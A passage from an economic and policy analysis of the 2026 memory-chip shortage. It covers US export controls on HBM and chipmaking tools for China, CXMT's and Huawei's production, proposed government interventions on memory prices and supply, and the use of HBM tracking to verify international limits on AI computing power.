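China could get around the HBM ban by making its own HBM, so the December 2024 rule also tightened controls on chipmaking machines. It added two foreign direct product rules and controls on 24 types of tools. One of the foreign direct product rules covers certain advanced tools bound for China, including those made outside the United States. The other covers a wider range of tools for 16 Chinese companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security had named as a concern.

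American machines are so common in chip factories that the bureau told exporters to treat any foreign tool containing a chip as potentially covered by the second rule. Tools from a list of allied countries are mostly exempt because those governments can impose their own controls, so the equipment limits depend heavily on what the allies decide.

The strictest limits apply to factories that make what the bureau calls advanced-node chips. For memory, the December 2024 definition covered NAND with 128 layers or more, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*. It covered DRAM with a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. Density alone would be a poor test for HBM, because vias take up space on the die and so lower its density. SK hynix's HBM3 die is well below the density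 limit, while its DDR4 chip from the same manufacturing generation is just above it. Vias don't change cell size, so a limit on cell area is harder to avoid. The bureau published more amendments in January 2025, so the current figures may differ.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license to buy controlled goods. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies, but it suspended that change in November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, an affiliate that isn't itself listed may be able to buy goods that its parent can't.

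| Control | Started | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | December 2024 | In force, including for stacks made abroad |
| H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | April 2025 | US signaled in July 2025 that it might allow sales |
| H200 and similar chips | January 2026 | Licenses available case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Tools for memory factories | Expanded December 2024 | Extension to affiliates on hold until January 10, 2027 |
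| Data centers serving Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until January 19, 2027 |

### What Chinese companies can make

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is based in Hefei and began in 2016. Industry estimates put its output at about 240,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, roughly 12% of the world's DRAM capacity. Its share of DRAM revenue has nearly doubled in a year, to 9%. It makes DDR5 and LPDDR5X as well as older types.

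CXMT reported revenue of $37.9 billion and net income of $18.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its shares rose almost 500% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July. The company had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) from the listing, less than a quarter of its net income for those nine months. It plans two more factories that would each process 100,000 wafers a month.

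CXMT is much further behind in HBM. By September 2026 it had begun risk production of HBM3E, making small batches before it had proved the process. Nvidia was shipping accelerators with HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT is at least two years behind, and more if its yields rise slowly. It had aimed to open an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026.

China is closer to the leaders in NAND than in DRAM. YMTC has been on the US Entity List since December 2022, yet it ships about a sixth of the world's NAND bits. Stacking more layers of cells doesn't require the extreme ultraviolet machines that makers of the newest DRAM use. YMTC still needs tools that can etch very deep holes, which US export controls aim to make hard to get.

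Huawei designs memory for its own accelerators. In September 2025 it announced two types, which it calls HBM, though the slower one is probably closer to LPDDR. The Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of the slower type and reads it at 1.6 terabytes per second. Another version of the chip, due in late 2026, would have 144 gigabytes of the faster type and read it at 4 terabytes per second, the same speed as Nvidia's H20. Huawei probably depends on other companies to make the DRAM dies.

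### How far memory limits Chinese AI chips

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Half of them need HBM, and Epoch's figures don't fully account for where it would come from. The rest of the stockpile would be enough for about 280,000. Smuggled HBM would be enough for another 230,000, if Huawei got all of it and had used none before 2026. Chinese memory makers would have to supply HBM for the remaining 240,000 or so, but CXMT had only reached risk production by September of that year. Huawei may have more foreign HBM than Epoch thinks, or it may build fewer chips.

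The other half, the 950PRs, use slower memory, which reduces Huawei's total bandwidth. If the 750,000 chips with HBM are all 910Cs, the 1.5 million accelerators will have a combined bandwidth of about 3.6 million terabytes per second, or about 5% of the total for AI chips worldwide in the first half of 2026. If every chip had HBM as fast as the 910C's, the combined bandwidth would be 4.8 million terabytes per second, a third more.

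The strongest evidence that memory is not the main limit on Chinese AI companies is the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Their combined memory bandwidth is 2.9 million terabytes per second, about 80% as much as everything Huawei is expected to build this year. The Chinese government has refused to approve the imports, which Reuters attributes to a wish to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. A lack of memory does hold these companies back, but part of the shortage now results from their own government's decision.

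### The dispute over buying Chinese memory

CXMT's ordinary DRAM is one of the few growing sources of supply during the shortage. In July 2026, a group of US lawmakers wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for a ban on imports of Chinese memory chips, according to *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026). They also wanted allied countries to keep the chips out of their supply chains. They called Chinese memory an "unacceptable risk" to security and said they were alarmed that Apple and other American technology companies were trying to buy it.

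Device makers want these chips because cloud providers outbid them for Korean and American memory, and most new factories won't help before 2028. Another supplier would also help them negotiate lower prices with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. If CXMT's two planned factories ran at full capacity and got as many bits from each wafer as the average maker, they would add almost 10% to the world's DRAM supply. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.2, this would lower prices by about 37%. CXMT's older technology probably yields fewer bits per wafer, so the effect would be smaller.

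That benefit comes from the factories, no matter who buys the chips. While CXMT can sell everything it makes, an order from Apple mostly takes memory from another customer, who then has to look elsewhere. The world price changes little unless the order leads CXMT to add capacity.

A ban on importing Chinese memory chips would also have a limited effect on prices, because Chinese phone, PC and server makers could probably use most of CXMT's output, leaving more Korean memory for everyone else. A ban that also covered finished devices would cost more, because many of the world's phones and laptops come from Chinese factories and every brand would have to prove which memory was in its products.

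The lawmakers' concern about depending on China has some basis. Investors linked to the Hefei government own 36.8% of CXMT. A law passed in 2022 bars the US federal government from buying or using CXMT's chips, and in June 2026 the Defense Department added it to a list of companies linked to the Chinese military. South Korean authorities arrested ten former Samsung employees in 2023 over the alleged theft of DRAM technology for CXMT. CXMT also didn't join the production cuts after 2022, so in the next slump it could take sales from Micron at prices Micron can't match for long.

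Another argument for a ban is that sales to Apple would help pay for CXMT's HBM, which would end up in Chinese accelerators. This argument is weak during the shortage, because CXMT earned $18.6 billion in nine months and doesn't need Apple's money to develop HBM. It would be stronger in a glut, when CXMT would be looking for customers and a large, steady order from Apple could keep its factories busy. A ban would hurt CXMT most then and help Micron more, but American device buyers would lose some of the low prices that usually follow a memory boom.

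### What the controls delayed and what they sped up

The HBM rule has had the clearest effect. It forced Huawei to ration its stockpile and put slower memory in half of this year's accelerators. The rule also left more HBM for American companies, and Epoch AI lists the collapse in Chinese demand as one reason the four largest US chip designers came to use nearly all of the supply.

The equipment controls have not stopped CXMT from making ordinary DRAM, and its market share has grown quickly. That is partly by design, since the bureau said it wanted to restrict advanced chips without seriously disrupting the rest of the industry. The controls probably slow CXMT's move to denser DRAM and HBM, but nobody can observe what it would have built without them. Some of the gap with SK hynix would exist anyway, because SK hynix has been making HBM for far longer.

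It is also hard to say how much the controls sped up China's own industry. Once Huawei could no longer buy foreign HBM, it had a strong reason to design a chip that didn't need it. But the state helped found CXMT in 2016, before the controls, and the bureau itself wrote that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades. CXMT's recent growth owes more to the shortage than to American policy, because record prices gave it money to invest. The refusal to import H200s is the clearest sign that Chinese leaders now prefer domestic chips even when they could buy better ones.

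China's efforts to replace foreign HBM could also raise the price of ordinary memory, because CXMT would have to make HBM on wafers it could have used for DDR5. At SK hynix's density, a wafer fits about 700 HBM3 dies of 2 gigabytes each. If half of them end up in working stacks, a wafer provides 700 gigabytes. The table shows how many wafers CXMT would need at that rate, and how much the price of ordinary DRAM would rise if the elasticities add up to 0.2.

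| Accelerators a year | Wafers a month | Share of CXMT's output | Share of world DRAM wafers | Rise in DRAM price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 with 128 GB | 11,000 | 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 1.5 million with 128 GB | 23,000 | 10% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 5 million with 288 GB | 171,000 | 71% | 8.3% | 54% |

The first row matches the number of Huawei accelerators that need HBM this year. At that scale, China could make all its own HBM with little effect on phone and PC makers, even if CXMT's yields were half as good as assumed here. CXMT has plenty of wafers, but the difficulty of making HBM well holds it back. The third row assumes China builds more accelerators in a year than the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, each with as much memory as a Blackwell Ultra. That would use most of CXMT's current output and make the shortage of ordinary memory much worse, unless CXMT's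 new factories were running by then.

Even if the US lifted its ban, making HBM for China would still reduce the supply of memory for phones and computers. If Samsung or SK hynix made it, they would have to take the wafers from their own DDR5 and LPDDR lines. They would need fewer wafers than CXMT for the same number of stacks because their technology is better.

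## Government options: protecting buyers and steering AI through memory

Companies that buy memory without long-term contracts can do little about the shortage, and some have asked governments to step in. Researchers who worry about advanced AI think governments might also use HBM to track or limit AI computing power, because almost every leading accelerator needs it and three companies make nearly all of it.

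### Requests for relief

On June 3, 2026, nine American trade associations wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The associations represent cable and rural broadband companies, telecom suppliers, medical device makers, carmakers and retailers. In NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), they warned of "significant and sustained near-term price increases" for households. They also feared shortages of cars and medical devices, and said small federal contractors were having trouble delivering what they had promised.

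The associations suggested using trade deals and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip plants, to get more memory factories built in the United States and allied countries. They also asked for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of redesigned products and closer monitoring of the memory market. They did not ask for price limits. Their most far-reaching request was for the government to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market", but they didn't explain how.

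SEMI, an association of more than 3,000 companies that make chips, chipmaking machines and materials, gave the industry's position on July 1 in its letter *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). It warned that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong "the demand downturn", by which it presumably meant the shortage. It argued that memory makers were already running their factories as hard as they could, building new ones quickly, and using long-term agreements to reserve supply for critical industries.

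SEMI's own figures fit this argument only in part. It expected spending on machines for memory factories to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and another 11% in 2027. The $37 billion for DRAM in 2026 is about 5% of the $682 billion in DRAM revenue that TrendForce's figures imply for that year. Makers could afford to buy far more machines, but they lack clean rooms to put them in. SEMI also said memory makers' bit output would grow 19% a year. That looks high, since Counterpoint expected about 7.5% from the major makers, and even NAND bits grew only 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

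Micron, SK hynix and Samsung all belong to the trade association SEMI (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). SEMI therefore represents the companies that gain most from high prices, along with machine makers that would gain from more factories. It asked for a longer and broader tax credit for chip factories, faster environmental permits, and temporary tax credits or deductions for people who buy electronics.

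### What governments have done

Lutnick has pressed Samsung and SK hynix to build memory factories in the United States, where only Micron makes memory wafers, according to 杨's *要求内存增产！美国行业团体致函特朗普政府，敦促应对AI引发的存储芯片供应危机*. In April, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, asked the Commerce Department to put domestic needs first so that American carmakers would have enough memory.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, thinks the department has made the shortage worse. In a July letter to Lutnick, published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he cited reports that the department had held up CHIPS Act grants to the two Korean companies. The previous administration had awarded $458 million towards an SK hynix plant in Indiana and $4.74 billion towards Samsung's factories in Texas.

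Paying the grants promptly would have done little for phone makers. 杨 describes the Indiana plant as a packaging site, and the Texas factories will make logic chips, so neither would produce DRAM wafers. Khanna's stronger argument is that uncertain grants discourage Korean companies from building the memory factories Lutnick wants.

Members of both parties also oppose using Chinese memory to ease the shortage. On July 16 the Republican chairman of the same committee, John Moolenaar, and a Democratic colleague, George Whitesides, urged Lutnick not to authorize American purchases of it, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). CTA's *Coalition Letter on Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs* argues that tariffs on chips under a national security law would add to price rises and delay more products.

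Asian governments mostly support memory makers through the tax system. SEMI says South Korea covers 20–30% of qualifying investment and 30–50% of research costs, while Taiwan credits up to 35% of research spending on advanced processes. Japan cuts corporate income tax by 20% and also offers grants. These incentives predate the shortage and affect where companies build more than how soon buyers get chips.

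### What each tool would do to supply

Under **priority allocation**, a government can order chipmakers to serve certain customers first. U.S. presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put national defense orders ahead of other orders. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 gives the European Commission a similar power in a declared crisis, over some chipmakers that have received public support. The EU has no large memory factory, so this power would be of little use in a DRAM shortage.

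Allocation moves memory between buyers without adding any. Suppose carmakers and medical device makers are short by 1% of the world's DRAM (an invented figure), and a government orders memory makers to supply it. If half of output is under contract and memory makers honor those contracts, buyers without contracts lose 2% of their supply. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.2, the price those buyers pay rises by about 11%. Taking the chips from cloud providers instead might not help, because the providers would buy replacements on the open market.

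An American order would also be hard to apply to Korean factories. Micron has about 21% of DRAM revenue, so covering the whole 1% alone would take nearly 5% of its output. Many cars and medical devices also need older types of DRAM, which Micron has been winding down. Faster approval of redesigned products could help these buyers more than priority on orders. Both groups of American lobbyists asked for this, and SEMI suggested that the Food and Drug Administration speed up approval of medical devices that use newer memory.

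**Price limits.** The best argument for a price limit is that makers would hardly cut output in response. At a supply elasticity of 0.05, halving the price worldwide would reduce supply by only about 3% in the short run, so nearly all of the effect would be a transfer of money from makers to buyers.

But if the elasticity of demand were 0.15, buyers would want 11% more memory at the lower price. Makers would have to choose which orders to fill, and they have favored their biggest customers all along. A limit in one country would work even less well, since makers could sell elsewhere.

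A price limit that covered only ordinary memory could also lead makers to shift wafers to HBM. TrendForce forecasts that HBM will sell for $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, HBM would bring in more revenue per wafer than DDR5 if a government held DDR5 below about $1.23 per gigabit. Makers would then have a reason to produce less of the memory that phones and PCs need. Over several years, lower expected profits would lead them to build fewer factories.

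**Tax relief for buyers.** SEMI's proposed credit would help the people who received it, but somebody else would get less memory. For a small subsidy on memory purchases, the effect on the market price is:

rise in price = subsidy × share of purchases covered × e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)

Here *e_d* and *e_s* are again the elasticities of demand and supply. If *e_d* is 0.15 and *e_s* is 0.05, a 20% subsidy for buyers of a tenth of the world's memory raises the price by 1.5%. Those buyers keep most of the benefit, and everyone else pays slightly more. If every buyer got the subsidy, the price would rise by 15%, so buyers would save only about 5% and most of the subsidy would go to memory makers.

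A credit works better for a small group of buyers than for a whole market. In January 2025, before the shortage, China introduced a subsidy that paid 15% of the price of phones and some other devices, up to 500 yuan. India could get a similar effect by cutting its sales tax on phones, which was 18% in 2025. Dropping the tax entirely would lower shop prices by about 15%, enough to cancel most of the 21% rise that Counterpoint found there in 2026. If many countries did the same, they would bid against one another for the same chips.

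**Factory subsidies.** Subsidies are the only tool on the list that directly adds memory, but the new supply takes years to arrive. In May SEMI (2026) and 23 of its members asked Congress for a multi-year extension of the federal tax credit, which now covers only factories begun by the end of 2026. A factory begun in 2027 would ship its first wafers in about 2030, so an extension would mainly help prepare for the next shortage. Even then, it might not raise total output much, since makers already have more cash than they can spend on construction. The credit could still persuade them to build in the United States instead of South Korea or Japan.

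**Stockpiles.** A government that bought memory now would make the shortage worse. At third-quarter prices, six months' supply for industries that use 1% of the world's DRAM would cost about $3.9 billion, up from about $0.9 billion a year earlier. Buying that much within a year would raise the price for everyone by about 2.5%. If new factories lead to a glut in 2028 or 2029, a government could build its stock cheaply, and its purchases would help memory makers through the slump. It would have to sell and replace the chips regularly, because memory bought for one generation of devices often doesn't fit the next.

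### Limiting HBM to free ordinary memory

A limit on HBM could move more memory to phone and PC makers within a year or so than any other measure, but none of the letters proposed one. If governments held HBM at 22% of the three largest makers' wafers, instead of the 30% that TrendForce forecasts for the end of 2027, those makers would produce 11% more conventional memory. That would lower its price by about 42% if the elasticities add up to 0.2.

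AI companies would have about 27% less HBM than in the forecast. They might respond by designing accelerators around LPDDR or graphics memory, which would offset some of the gain. They might also buy fewer of the ordinary servers that go with accelerators, which would increase the gain.

Memory makers would fight such a limit. DDR5 has recently earned more per wafer than HBM, but under the limit they would sell 11% more conventional memory at a 42% lower price, which would cut their revenue from it by about a third. South Korea, home to two of the three makers, would lose export income. A government that already wanted AI to grow more slowly would get cheaper phones as a side benefit.

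### Testing memory as a way to govern AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can govern AI more easily through computing power than through data or algorithms. Large AI computers are easy to detect because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. An owner can exclude others from a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are easy to count and measure. A handful of companies control the main steps in making them.

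Their argument is about AI chips and the data centers that house them. Memory has some of the same properties, but HBM and ordinary DRAM differ greatly.

| Property | HBM | Ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | At the factory and packaging plant, but hardly in transit | Chips for AI servers look like chips for other uses |
| Excludable | Makers can refuse new sales, but can't recall old stacks | Only by restricting many harmless buyers |
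| Countable | Yes, though computing power per gigabyte varies | In total, but not by use |
| Few suppliers | Three makers, with a Chinese rival starting | Three makers have 88% of revenue, CXMT 9% |

**Detection.** An HBM stack is much easier to hide than a data center. It covers about 100 square millimeters and is less than a millimeter tall. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped to China in December 2024 would take up about half a cubic meter without their trays. Inspectors could track stacks reliably only by starting at the factory.

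Counting memory chips at the factory becomes more useful as data centers get smaller, because smaller sites are harder to find by satellite and a factory count doesn't depend on the size of the building where the chips end up. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, estimates that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like that of other buildings, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

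But it would have to be very accurate. Nvidia's shipments of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month use about 6.9 million HBM stacks a year. Inspectors who lost track of 1% of them would miss enough memory for 8,600 Rubin GPUs, which can do as much arithmetic as about 35,000 H100s. Analysts now estimate HBM use from company revenue, and their estimates are far less precise than that.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can refuse to sell HBM to a customer, and US export controls already require them to refuse most sales to China. But nobody can switch off or recall HBM that a customer already owns, as Huawei's stockpile showed.

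A government that tried to withhold ordinary DRAM from AI companies would have to license sales of a product found in nearly every electronic device. Most DRAM goes into things other than servers, and many servers do no AI work. A distributor could buy modules meant for PCs and resell them to a data center. Phone makers, hospitals and schools would bear most of the paperwork, and AI companies would probably still get their memory.

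Sastry and colleagues list memory capacity and bandwidth among the measurable features of a chip. HBM is easy to count in stacks or gigabytes, though the total is only a rough guide to computing power. Ordinary memory is also easy to count, but AI racks and phones use the same kind of LPDDR chip, so the total doesn't show how much is used for AI.

The HBM market scores 4,174 on the concentration index that Akimitsu uses, and the market for all DRAM scores about 2,800, based on Counterpoint's revenue shares for the third quarter of 2026. Both are above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Ordinary DRAM is hard to control more because of its many buyers and uses than because of its sellers.

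Other steps in making accelerators are more concentrated than HBM. Akimitsu gives a concentration score of 8,100 for advanced packaging, which TSMC dominates, and the maximum of 10,000 for the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes. A government that could act at only one step would do better to choose packaging or lithography. HBM is still useful because its makers are separate from TSMC and based in other countries. Their sales records can be checked against TSMC's, so anyone hiding accelerators would have to deceive both TSMC and the HBM makers.

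Two of the three HBM makers, Samsung and SK hynix, are South Korean, so the United States can't run such a system alone. US export controls already apply to their factories, but inspections and shared sales records would need South Korea's consent, and both companies would want protection for their customers' secrets.

### Proposals for reporting, tracking and licensing

The simplest proposal is mandatory reporting. In 2023 the US government ordered owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the United States, the EU and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures that companies report. HBM makers could provide a partial check by reporting how many stacks they deliver to each customer.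 The trade associations' request for close tracking of the memory market calls for the same kind of data, but for a different reason.

Other researchers have designed systems for an international agreement to limit AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) list factory inspections, inventory audits, and a chain of custody in which companies document every transfer of chip components. They also describe shared export controls under which an international authority would license sales of AI chips and major components to certain countries. They warn that it would be hard to stop a country from leaving such an arrangement.

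For HBM, a chain of custody would probably require an identifier for each stack. The maker could store a number in the stack's base die and record which customer bought the stack. The packaging company would then record which accelerator the stack went into, and inspectors could compare the two lists. They would still need access to the finished accelerator, since a number in a database doesn't show where the stack is.

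With such records, inspectors could estimate the largest number of accelerators that a country might be hiding:

hidden accelerators ≤ (stacks delivered − stacks in declared accelerators − stacks in storage − stacks lost in packaging) ÷ stacks per accelerator

Suppose makers have delivered 20 million stacks, and inspectors find 18 million in declared accelerators and 900,000 in storage. If packaging ruined 1 million stacks (5%), the other 100,000 are missing, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. If packaging ruined only 800,000 (4%), 300,000 are missing, enough for 37,500 accelerators. A country could therefore hide chips by exaggerating its packaging losses.

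*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would count broken AI chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction and would ban salvaging their parts without permission. If inspectors applied the same rule to failed packages and spare stacks, a claimed loss would need physical proof. The ban on salvage would also stop a buyer from importing a weak accelerator to remove its HBM.

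The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any group of connected AI chips with more computing power or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes, is meant to prevent illegal training spread over several small groups of chips. Governments would keep a register of the monitored groups, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

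The memory limit matters for chips like Nvidia's H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100. An owner could connect 106 H20s without reaching the limit on computing power, but 14 would exceed the memory limit because each has 96 gigabytes. The drafters still treat operations per second as the more important measure.

This rule would cover some designs that a count of HBM sales would miss. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of slower memory, so 11 of these chips would exceed the limit whether or not the memory counts as HBM. The memory limit would miss chips that keep their data in SRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 has about 500 megabytes, so it would take more than 2,500 of them to exceed 1,280 gigabytes, and only the limit on computing power would catch them. An agreement would need both limits and would have to count finished accelerators as well as HBM.

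Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further and limit production. Chipmakers would need a license to make processors above certain thresholds, which could include memory bandwidth, and inspectors would compare production records with factory output and shipping data. A bandwidth threshold would cover chips that run AI models well even if they train them poorly, but it would need frequent revision, since bandwidth per chip rose almost sixfold between the H100 and Rubin.

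### Stopping new chips and finding old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored data centers within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. HBM could help most with monitoring new chips. Few companies make HBM, package accelerators or build lithography machines, so governments could track new chips from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production.

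HBM makers could stop the supply of new accelerators within a few months, once companies had used up their stocks. If the total memory bandwidth of AI chips kept growing 4.1-fold a year, as it has recently, a year without new accelerators would leave the world with about a quarter of the bandwidth it would otherwise have had.

Existing accelerators would keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Old HBM sales records could show that these chips exist and perhaps who first bought the memory, but not where the chips are now.

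Memory records also can't show what a chip is doing, since the same accelerator can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor. That processor could confirm, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip.

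Nobody has such a system ready. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years before enough chips have it. Counting HBM requires no change to the chips, so governments could start years earlier. The count could serve as an interim check on new production, but inspectors would still have to visit data centers to see how companies use the chips.

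How long governments have to do this depends largely on China. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to spread out in the next few years, while Ansari argues that the opportunity is already shrinking. For HBM, the evidence seems to fit Ansari's view better, because CXMT has already begun trial production of HBM3E and has enough wafers to supply Huawei if it can raise its yields.

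Restrictions aimed at China give it a reason to speed this up. Under an agreement that included China, CXMT would be a fourth company to inspect instead of a way around the rules. Both countries would have to accept foreign inspectors, China in CXMT's factories and the United States in Micron's.
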